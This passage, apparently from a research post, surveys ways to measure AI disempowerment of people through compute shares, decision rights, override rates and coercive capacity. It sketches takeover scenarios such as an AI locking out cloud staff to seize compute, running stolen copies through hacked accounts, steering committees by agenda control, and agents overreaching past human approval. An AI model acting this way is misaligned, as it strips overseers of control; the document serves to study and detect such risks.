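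People can also lose control while their incomes rise. Suppose household income doubles over twenty years because the government distributes the profits of AI companies, while AI systems come to run the government and elections stop affecting what it does. People would have record incomes but no way to stop the payments from ending.

Some kinds of power barely appear in economic statistics. Supreme court judges receive a negligible part of national income, but they can strike down laws that affect the whole country. If they came to rely on an AI system that cost a few cents a question, the system could influence their decisions while accounting for almost none of GDP.

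### Early warnings and false alarms

Economic measures are most likely to give early warning of gradual disempowerment if it begins in the labour market. The labour share and hours worked would fall together, AI's share of GDP would rise, and governments would get less of their revenue from wages, perhaps years before voters found they could no longer change policy. AI's share of GDP might be the last of these to move. Korinek and McKelvey expect that if AI becomes a close substitute for workers, its prices may stop falling so fast, and the growth in capacity that low prices had concealed could then suddenly appear in headline statistics.

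A sudden takeover might come without economic warning. AI systems could account for only 1 per cent of GDP the day before they seized weapons or computer networks.

Economic measures of AI's power can produce false alarms. A shortage of chips could raise the price of AI, and so its share of GDP, without anyone relying on it more. AI's share of tasks could soar if AI systems did millions of small jobs that people could easily take back or had never bothered to do. The labour share can fall because unions weaken or profits rise. In 2026 it reached record lows in the United States, although hours worked were steady and AI had produced less than 1 per cent of GDP the year before. A forecaster who treated a record low as a sign of disempowerment would have raised a false alarm, unless they also required a sustained fall in hours worked.

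## Measuring power by compute

An AI system can become powerful without earning money, but it needs chips to run. Compute limits how many AI systems can work at once and how fast they work, and a developer who wants more compute may have to wait for it. The US think tank CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of compute, because suppliers need years to add manufacturing capacity.

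Analysts can also count chips more easily than decisions or influence, since a few companies sell most of them and publish their revenues. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset, the unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak speed at a standard kind of calculation with that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for instance, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. (The training-compute thresholds in some laws are different, because they count the calculations that went into a single model.)

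### Four meanings of "compute share"

A holder's compute share could mean the share of chips that it owns, that it rents, that run its models, or that it can physically switch off. In the hypothetical data centre below, a different party counts as the holder under each definition.

| Meaning | Holder | Where the evidence would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the chips | A small cloud company | Chip sales and company accounts |
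| Rents the chips | A large cloud company, which lets its customers use them | Cloud contracts |
| Has its models running on them | An AI developer | Usage records |
| Can switch them off | The property company that runs the building and its power supply | Site inspections and contracts |

Each of the four has 100 per cent of this data centre by one meaning and none of it by the other three.

Real arrangements are nearly as complicated. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival xAI. Bresnick's *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) argues that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models spread.

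A developer may also have little control over the chips that run its models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, using compute that might equal a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that OpenAI may be unable to move this compute to research and has received no share of the revenue since April 2026. It would be odd to count those chips toward OpenAI's power.

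The ability to switch chips off is harder to turn into a share, because several parties can have it at once. The property company, the electricity grid operator and the government could each shut down the same data centre, so each would be credited with all of it and their shares would add up to 300 per cent. It makes more sense to measure how much of the world's compute people could switch off at all, and to credit the rest to AI systems. This applies the override rule to chips and has the same weakness, because a government might be able to cut the power to a data centre but not dare to if hospitals and banks depend on it.

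An analyst would also need to know where the chips are. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that Epoch AI's list of more than 60 large sites, some still under construction, covered only about 27 per cent of deployed AI compute in July 2026.

### Which companies own the chips

Most available data on compute are about ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

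Epoch AI estimates these figures from chip sellers' revenues, analysts' reports and the big buyers' capital spending. In April 2026 it removed about 1 million H100-equivalents that it had counted by mistake, around 5 per cent of the total, and two weeks later it added chips smuggled into China (Epoch AI, 2026). If the 71 per cent predates both changes, the first would raise it to about 75 per cent and the second would lower it to about 72, so the published figure is still roughly right.

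Stead and Hobbs say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two thirds of global AI compute. This doesn't fit the ownership data, which show that those three companies and Oracle together own about 60 per cent, and Meta about 11 per cent.

The wording resembles an Epoch AI summary in which five named companies "now control about two-thirds of the world's compute". The three names in the claim, however, match a figure for a different market. In CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, Synergy Research Group puts Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 67 per cent of business spending on cloud infrastructure, which includes much besides AI. (The individual shares CRN lists add up to only 63 per cent.) Whichever is the source, the claim is accurate only if it names five companies and refers to ownership.

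The ranking by chips used differs from the ranking by chips owned. The table shows both in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, combining Epoch AI's ownership estimates with the usage estimates in its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Company | Owned | Used for its leading AI models and research |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | about 0.6 | 0.6 |
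| OpenAI | very little | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.2 |

OpenAI was probably the largest user of the five, though it owned almost none of what it used. Its lead is uncertain because Google's AI laboratory might have used between 1.0 and 2.5 million. The rest of Google's chips served cloud customers and products such as its advertising systems.

### Which countries have the chips

Customs records help show where AI chips go, because manufacturers package nearly all advanced ones in Taiwan and then export them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, says that the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Counting chips instead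 of computing power would nearly double China's share, to about 18 per cent, because many of its chips are weaker models.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This figure excludes smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI attributes to the foreign cloud companies.

Neither location nor ownership shows what a government can do with the chips. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries have a position in each. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. The Swiss government could perhaps tax or regulate its companies, and the Vietnamese government could close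 a factory, but Liu and Turobov stress that neither a company's headquarters nor an activity's location establishes government control by itself.

### Concentration in a single number

The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated a set of shares is. It is the sum of the squared shares, so it equals 1 when one owner holds everything and 0.1 when ten owners hold equal shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal owners that would produce the same index.

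For companies that own AI chips, Google's 25 per cent contributes 0.063 and Meta's 11 per cent contributes 0.012. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle own about 35 per cent between them. An equal split would contribute 0.041, and the most lopsided split that doesn't put another company ahead of Google would contribute 0.073. The remaining 29 per cent adds less than 0.01, provided that none of its owners has more than about 3 per cent:

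0.063 + 0.012 + (0.041 to 0.073) + (0 to 0.01) ≈ 0.12 to 0.16

The same method gives very different results for other holders.

| Holders | Index | Equivalent number of equal holders |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, each acting alone | 0.12 to 0.16 | 6 to 9 |
| The same companies, if the five largest acted together | about 0.5 | 2 |
| Countries where the chips are | 0.53 to 0.54 | just under 2 |

In the first row, ownership of compute looks fairly well spread. A developer that has a dispute with one cloud company can go to another, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both added suppliers. The third row is more worrying if the US government can tell companies on its territory what to do with their chips. Which row matters depends on who can give orders to whom, which the index doesn't measure.

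It also can't be calculated properly for users. The five AI developers in the earlier table used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the roughly 16 million that were probably in operation at the end of 2025. Their shares add only about 0.03 to it, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the other 62 per cent.

The use of compute could become concentrated quickly. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute, their compute grows a third faster than the total, and they have about 80 per cent within five years. Their shares alone would then put the index for users at 0.32 or more. If they rented all their compute from today's cloud companies, the index for owners might not change.

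### Hidden chips and stolen use

Smuggling is the best-documented gap in the data. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Including them would raise the Chinese companies' share from just over 5 per cent to between 6 and 12 per cent.

The evidence on chips smuggled into China is indirect. Epoch AI relied partly on journalists' interviews, sale contracts and photographs of smuggled chips. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, close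 to the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI reported for its whole fleet at the end of 2025. Even legal Chinese data centres are poorly documented, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available figures as lower bounds.

Stolen use would be even harder to find, because the chips would still be at their recorded locations. If an AI system ran copies of itself through a hacked cloud account, nobody would have to buy, move or smuggle chips, and the cloud company would record ordinary use by a paying customer.

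### What compute shares show in a takeover

Suppose an AI system that schedules work for several cloud companies locks out their staff and takes over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. The companies still legally own every chip, and the cloud accounts stay in their customers' names. The share of compute held by AI would change as follows.

| AI share of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
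| Owned by AI systems | 0% | 0% |
| Rented by AI systems | 0% | 0% |
| Running AI systems | about 100% | about 100% |
| Beyond people's power to switch off | 0% | 60% |

AI's share of compute stays at zero if we measure it by ownership, as it did for the freight company. Measuring it by use fails in the opposite way, because AI systems already use nearly all the compute on chips made to run them.

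Only the last row changes, and it has the least data. It might also change too late to help, because in a sudden takeover people wouldn't learn that they couldn't switch the chips off until they tried. An earlier sign might be the share of compute that AI systems allocate without human approval, which resembles unsupervised spending. Cloud companies could calculate this share from their records of who or what starts each job. A high figure would show where to test whether people could still stop the jobs.

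### An upper limit on AI labour

Compute is more useful for working out how much AI systems could do. The most work they can do at any time is:

AI labour = compute available to run models × work done per unit of compute

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and each could do the work of five people. If half the chips are busy with research and training, as OpenAI's roughly were in 2025, the other half could do the work of 50 million people. An AI system that stole 1 per cent of the working half could do the work of 500,000 people, so a share too small to notice in the ownership data might still be dangerous. (The five workers per chip are an invented figure.)

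The limit holds only for a stated level of efficiency, and efficiency changes fast. H100-equivalents compare chips by peak calculating speed, but a chip's memory and its connections to other chips also affect how well it runs AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold by a measure that includes memory and connections. Tracking computing capacity alone would have missed more than half of the growth in capacity to run agents.

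Better software raises the limit further. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and expects small, cheap models to catch up quickly with today's best ones. A limit calculated a year ago could therefore be far too low, even if nobody had bought a chip since.

Software efficiency can change each developer's share of AI labour as well as the total. Suppose one developer has 60 units of compute and its rival has 40, but the rival's software gets three times as much work from each chip. The rival can then do 120 units of work to the first developer's 60, so it has two thirds of the AI labour with two fifths of the compute.

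The limit can still rule out some takeover scenarios if the figure for efficiency is up to date. If a scenario requires stolen copies of a model to do the work of 10 million people, and each H100-equivalent can do the work of five people, the copies need 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and cloud companies would find a theft on that scale hard to miss. However, a count of chips can't be used to determine how many of the systems doing legitimate work might turn against people.

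## Measuring power by decision rights

Chips limit how much work AI systems can do, but people could run millions of AI systems and still make every important decision themselves. Decision rights are a closer measure of human control than output or compute, but they are harder to observe. Official records usually show who signed a decision, and that person may have had little part in making it.

### Formal and real authority

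*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but top executives may dominate the board and often approve whatever their divisions propose.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate look into a set of possible projects, and each of them learns either everything about the projects or nothing. A boss who has learned everything picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it, because some projects are terrible and she can't tell which. She could overrule him, but he has real authority. If the boss is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, then:

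P(the subordinate's judgment settles the matter) = (1 − E) × e

The same reasoning applies to a person who approves AI recommendations. Suppose a planning official studies 10 per cent of applications closely enough to form her own view, and an AI system can work out a recommendation for 90 per cent. The AI system's judgment settles 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases. If her caseload grows and she can study only 2 per cent, that rises to 88 per cent. Her signature is on every permit throughout. (These figures, and those in the other worked examples below, are invented illustrations.)

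Aghion and Tirole expect several conditions to shift real authority to subordinates, including overloaded superiors, urgent decisions, and rules that require several superiors to agree before any of them can intervene. Thesis examiners who first see the work when it is finished usually have to accept it. An AI system that produces recommendations faster than anyone can read them puts its supervisor in a similar position.

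Accepting a recommendation can still be sensible. Suppose the best outcome of each planning case is worth 100 to the official, and the AI system's preferred outcome is worth 80 to her on average. She gets 0.1 × 100 + 0.81 × 80, or about 75 per case. If the system's aims change so that its preferred outcome is worth 20 to her, she gets about 26. The AI system has the same real authority in both situations, so a measure of decision rights shows who decides without measuring how good the decisions are.

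Formal authority also affects how much people learn about a decision. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans model an employer who can let either a worker or an AI system decide. The employer may choose the worker even if the AI system's choices suit the employer better, because workers put more effort into understanding a decision that is theirs to make. By the same logic, a reviewer who expects the AI system's choice to prevail has little reason to study the case.

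Researchers have collected little evidence on who holds authority in workplaces that use AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred work and technology and found direct evidence about decision authority in only 14.

### Why counting votes misleads

The number of votes each member of a board or committee holds is known, but it can be a poor measure of their formal authority. Suppose three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51. The member with 50 votes needs one partner, and the member with 1 vote is as useful for this as the member with 49. The two smaller members have only 50 votes between them, so they can't pass a motion without the largest member.

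The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, expresses this as a number. The calculation covers every possible order in which the members could join a motion's supporters one at a time. In each order, one member's votes turn a losing group into a winning one. A member's index is the fraction of orders in which they are that member.

| Order of joining (by votes held) | Member who brings the total to 51 or more |
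|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 49 |
| 50, 1, 49 | 1 |
| 49, 50, 1 | 50 |
| 49, 1, 50 | 50 |
| 1, 50, 49 | 50 |
| 1, 49, 50 | 50 |

The indices are 2/3 for the member with 50 votes and 1/6 for each of the others, so the member with 49 votes has no more power than the member with one. An AI system in either of these two positions would have about 17 per cent of the voting power.

A related measure, the Banzhaf index, counts the winning groups that would lose if a given member left, regardless of the order in which members joined. The three winning groups are 50 with 49, 50 with 1, and all three together. The largest member is essential to all of them and each of the others to one, so their shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The two indices give the largest member different shares, but both give the two smaller members equal shares. I know of no general reason to prefer one index for AI.

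Both indices treat the members as independent, which AI systems may not be. If two AI systems held the 49 votes and the 1 vote and always voted together, they would act as a single member with 50 votes, facing another member with 50. Neither side could pass anything alone, so the AI systems' combined Shapley–Shubik index would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. The indices also leave out persuasion, so an AI adviser without a vote scores zero even if every member does what it recommends.

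### The RAND model

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, a US research organisation, apply similar mathematics to the loss of human control. Their model describes groups by their decisive coalitions, the sets of decision makers who can settle an outcome whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive.

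Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which groups can settle a decision
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, including how many of their members are human

They also describe three pathways by which people lose influence. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain a say in them. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape the options that reach the people who decide.

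A five-person town committee that decides by majority can illustrate all three. Any three members can settle a matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions.

| Committee | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | Members in each minimal coalition | Minimal coalitions with only humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 16 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people, after the town abolishes two seats | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
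| Three people and two AI systems | 16 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Five people, with an AI system choosing the shortlist | 16 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

Disenfranchisement happens when the town automates the work of two members and abolishes their seats. Two people can then make decisions that used to take three. Every coalition is still human, so this changes the number and size of coalitions but not their composition.

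If the town instead gives those two seats to AI systems, there are still ten minimal coalitions of the same size, but nine of them include an AI system, even though people hold 60 per cent of the seats. The two AI systems need only one person's vote to win. With a third seat they would need none, so going from two seats to three matters far more than going from one to two.

Agenda control leaves every number in the table as it was. Suppose the committee can afford a library, a park or a road. Two members rank them library, park, road. Two others prefer the park, then the road, then the library, and the fifth prefers the road, then the library, then the park. A majority would choose the library over the park, the park over the road, and the road over the library. An AI system that puts only two of these options to a vote can therefore get any result it wants:

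| Shortlist | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Library and park | Library | 3 to 2 |
| Park and road | Park | 4 to 1 |
| Road and library | Road | 3 to 2 |

The five people vote freely each time, but the AI system decides the outcome by choosing which options are on the list. To detect this, an analyst has to check which coalitions could choose an option that the AI system left off. For example, if it leaves off the library, three members can still choose it if members can add options themselves, but otherwise not even all five together can.

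Human chairs and civil servants also control agendas, and some of this is unavoidable. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) discusses a well-known difficulty in social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A rule that nobody can manipulate by changing the options may require either a dictator or sometimes overturning a preference everyone shares. A useful measure would therefore compare AI agenda control with the human control it replaces.

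### The end state and its assumptions

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) describes the same structure in a more general setting. The winning coalitions are one group and every larger group that contains it. Each member of that group has a veto, and everyone outside it is powerless. If the group has one member, that member is a dictator.

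This condition alone doesn't show that AI has taken over. Twelve people who rule a country by agreement among themselves would meet it, but that is power concentration rather than AI takeover. A village where every resident has to consent to every decision would also meet it, because the only decisive coalition is the whole village. Who is in the coalition and how many people are outside it matter at least as much as whether there is only one.

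The mathematics doesn't establish that the end state is permanent either. Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) gives three reasons why it might be: AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. These are plausible predictions about institutions, but they don't follow from the mathematics. Revolts have overthrown human dictators who held every formal power, and whether a revolt against AI systems could succeed depends on factors that a list of coalitions leaves out.

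Applying the metrics also requires knowing who takes part in a decision and what rule determines the outcome. This is feasible for a court or a parliament, but harder for a company where the real decision happens in a conversation before the meeting. If the analyst identifies the decisive coalitions from formal rules, they will mistake nominal approval for human power. The planning official would be the only decisive coalition in her office, and an entirely human one, even though the AI system settled 81 per cent of the cases. The model is therefore most useful once someone has worked out who has real authority.

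### Override rates

Boudreaux suggests warning signs such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles. Override rates are probably the easiest to collect, since software can record each time a person rejects or changes a recommendation.

A low override rate, though, can mean either that the AI makes few mistakes or that reviewers miss most of them. Suppose the AI system in one office makes mistakes in 2.5 per cent of cases and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, while the system in another office makes mistakes in 20 per cent of cases and reviewers catch 10 per cent. Reviewers override 2 per cent of recommendations in both offices, but only the first office has effective review.

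Agreeing with an AI system is also different from being influenced by it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges in one study followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. In a laboratory study in the same review, participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7 per cent of cases. These results need not conflict, because a judge who follows a recommendation may have already agreed with it.

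Recording people's views before they see the advice helps to separate the two. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above 25 per cent, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched to the AI's answer in 67 of 560 assessments, or 12 per cent. In 29 of these the switch corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The study therefore puts the rate of harmful deference at about 7 per cent of the 560 assessments. That probably understates how often experts give in to wrong advice, since the 560 include cases where the advice was right.

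Override rates can drift in either direction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their earlier habits. Programmers who review AI-written code seem instead to have become less likely to override it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews over about seven months and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

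Yu and colleagues think that reviewers were becoming less careful. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. But the study didn't measure code quality directly, and if the AI systems had improved, it would have been reasonable to approve more of their work with fewer comments. Most of the later reviews still didn't end in approval, so reviewers were far from consenting automatically.

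A high override rate can mean that people are rejecting good advice. Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so reject AI advice when they need it most. He recommends that decision makers who know they make this mistake commit in advance to defer to the AI. Such a commitment could improve decisions while giving the AI system more real authority. Whether it also reduces human control depends on whether people can revoke it later.

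### Randomising the advice

The cleanest way to measure an AI system's influence is to change its advice at random and see whether people's decisions change with it. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) did this with 50 professional analysts who used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for farmers. The analysts made four analytical choices and then recommended whether to expand or end the programme. The choices included whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and whether to study all farms in a cooperative or only those enrolled in the programme (Turner 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

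Both options were defensible each time. A coin flip determined which one the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. They chose the agent's favourite in 86 per cent of the analytical decisions. Dahl's measure of power, adapted to compare two pieces of advice, is the chance that an analyst picks an option when the agent favours it minus the chance when the agent favours the alternative:

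M ≈ 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72

The coin flip also solves Dahl's chameleon problem. If chance determines an agent's advice, the agent can't get credit for guessing what the analyst was going to do.

The agent's push for a particular final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could plausibly be due to chance. But the agent's positions on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This resembles agenda control, because the agent affected the conclusion mostly through the choices that led up to it.

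The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of whether experts really make the decisions that matter when they work with agents. The trial is strong evidence that the agent influenced the analysts, but weaker evidence that they deferred to it blindly. The agent made honest arguments for reasonable options, the farming cooperative was fictional, and people might resist more if they thought the advice was wrong or had to live with the result.

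### Planted errors and time spent

An organisation can test whether reviewers would notice bad advice by deliberately giving them some. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends sending reviewers harmless but materially incorrect proposals and blocking the resulting actions before they take effect. If reviewers approve most of these proposals, the AI system has more autonomy in practice than company policy allows.

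Experiments suggest that people would miss many of an AI agent's attempts to do more than it should. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent that sometimes overreached in this way. The group with ordinary human approval let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were asked about (40 per cent). Another group wrote rules for the agent in advance, and approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions that still came to them for a decision. The two groups faced different mixes of actions, so this doesn't show that writing rules made people less careful.

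The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A test in which reviewers can reject a proposal with one click may therefore overstate how often they would reject proposals in a job where each rejection requires filling in a form.

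The choice of planted errors can also distort the result. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers caught 89 per cent of one kind of planted error and between 44 and 67 per cent of the other kinds. The reviewers appear to have been AI models rather than people. An organisation that planted only the easy kind would think its review process was much better than it was. It makes sense to copy mistakes the AI system has made, and to include some that serve a plausible but unwanted goal, since those matter most in a takeover.

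Planted errors don't test for every reason a reviewer might fail to act. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people may spot a problem and still do nothing because they fear liability, or may respond too slowly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding a system should not hurt a reviewer's career. If managers judge staff by the number of cases they close, every override counts against the person who makes it.

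Time spent on each decision is a useful supplementary measure only when that time is very short. Nobody can read a 40-page file in 20 seconds, so an approval that fast is nominal. A long delay shows very little. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time between the submission of code and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours even as reviewers commented less. The code was probably waiting in a queue for most of that time. An analyst needs to know how long a person spent actively examining the case.

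### Running without the AI

These tests show whose judgment settles decisions now, but not whether people could regain the power to decide, which matters more for human control. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess their "reversibility capacity", meaning whether they could restore human decision-making and still have the expertise and institutions it requires.

A direct way to test whether people could manage without an AI system is to switch it off for a while. Suppose a benefits office normally settles 1,000 claims a day with an AI system. In a two-week trial without it, staff settle 700 a day at first and 850 by the end, with no more errors than before. The office could manage without AI, though more slowly. If staff instead settle 50 a day and can't explain the rules they are applying, their right to overrule the system gives them little power. *Agent Reliability Profiles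 in Financial Services* suggests recording both how long people take to acknowledge a handover and how long they take to regain competent control. These times could be very different.

Short trials probably make people look more capable than they are. Staff can postpone difficult cases for two weeks but not for two years, and one office can borrow experts from another in a way that a whole country can't. Organisations also need to repeat the trials, because skills fade. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, may no longer be able to notice what a draft has left out.

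Expertise seems to help people keep real authority. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large US company uses for hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more willing to finish less of the test so they could check the agent's work. With only 20 participants, this evidence is suggestive at best, but it fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a boss has real authority only when she is informed.

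### Which decisions to count

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The word "major" is essential because decisions differ enormously in importance. Suppose a company makes 9,900 routine purchases of $10,000 each and 100 major decisions worth $9 million each. If AI systems make all the purchases and 10 of the major decisions, they make 99.1% of the company's decisions but only 10% of the major ones.

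| Way of counting | AI share |
|---|---|
| All decisions, counted equally | 99% |
| All decisions, weighted by money | 19% |
| Major decisions only | 10% |

The division of labour in practice can be just as uneven. In its research on Claude Code, Anthropic found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how. The agent may make hundreds of choices for each one the user makes, but they all serve the purpose the user chose.

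AI companies would be a natural place to start measuring, since they probably delegate more to AI than anyone else. According to *rTaste* (2026), leading AI companies report that agents write much of their code. But a risk assessment by the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that any of four such companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The AI share of major decisions there may therefore have been close to zero. The trial with analysts suggests this estimate could be too low, because managers who set a budget after consulting an agent might not know how much it had influenced them.

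Weighting decisions by the money involved is convenient but works poorly for many public decisions. Appointing a judge costs almost nothing, and choosing a military target may cost less than repairing a road. An alternative is to list the major decisions in advance, such as budgets, senior appointments, mergers, closures and changes to the organisation's own rules. Rule changes deserve particular attention because whoever makes them can reassign all the other decisions. Making the list involves judgment, so it would be wise to calculate the AI share under several weightings and check whether the conclusion holds.

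A harder objection to counting decisions is that most are never recorded. A manager drops an idea before proposing it, or two ministers agree on a policy over lunch. Software logs an AI system's actions more completely than people record their own, so a count based on logs will tend to overstate the AI share. Unrecorded AI advice has the opposite effect. If an official follows a chatbot's suggestion and doesn't mention it, the decision is counted as hers.

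Analysts could reduce both errors by starting from outcomes. They might pick 200 closed schools, cancelled contracts and new regulations at random. They could then interview the people involved and read their documents to find out who proposed each change, who removed the alternatives and who could have stopped it. This would be slow and expensive, and it would still miss schools that stayed open because nobody saw a proposal to close them.

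## Measuring power by coercive capacity

The argument for ranking coercive capacity above the other measures is that its holder can acquire property, offices and machines without anyone's consent. Whoever commands soldiers can take factories, bank accounts and data centres. The right to make a decision is also of little use to someone who can't defend it. An official whose signature the law requires can quickly lose her authority if soldiers occupy her ministry. Realist scholars of international relations reason similarly, treating war as the last resort in any dispute and military strength as the key to competition between states.

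Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, rejects any permanent ranking of this kind. He argues that superior military power generally decides neither wars nor peacetime rivalries. The United States failed to achieve its goals in Vietnam, though few people would call it the less powerful side, and nuclear-armed states have had serious disputes without using significant force against each other. Military force also depends on wages, fuel, ammunition and people who follow orders.

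Force can overcome some of these dependencies more easily than others. Soldiers can seize a treasury to pay their own wages, but a commander can't compel his soldiers unless other soldiers obey him. AI-run weapons could remove the commander's dependence on soldiers, so a measure of AI's coercive capacity has to track obedience as well as weapons.

### The national capability index

The measure that political scientists use most is the Composite Index of National Capability. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* provides it for the world's states from 1816 to 2022. It has six components: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. For each one, the researchers divide a state's figure by the total for all states, and then they average the six shares:

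Index = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) ÷ 6

A state with 20 per cent of the world's military spending, 10 per cent of its soldiers, 15 per cent of its energy use, 5 per cent of its steel, 4 per cent of its city dwellers and 6 per cent of its people would score 0.10. (The figures in this and the other worked examples below are invented illustrations.)

A single bad figure can change the index a great deal. One version gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of about 1 million, and correcting the typo lowered Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. Scholars built such indexes to explain broad patterns in the past, and Kitchen thinks it is a mistake to read them as measures of a state's present ability to impose its will.

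Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that most calculations of power ignore costs because they rely on gross indicators such as population and GDP. He would subtract a country's liabilities from its assets to get its net resources, a method that reveals weaknesses in countries such as China. Military spending has a similar flaw as a measure. Kitchen points out that cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement raise it without adding capability, and that it leaves out weapons bought in earlier years.

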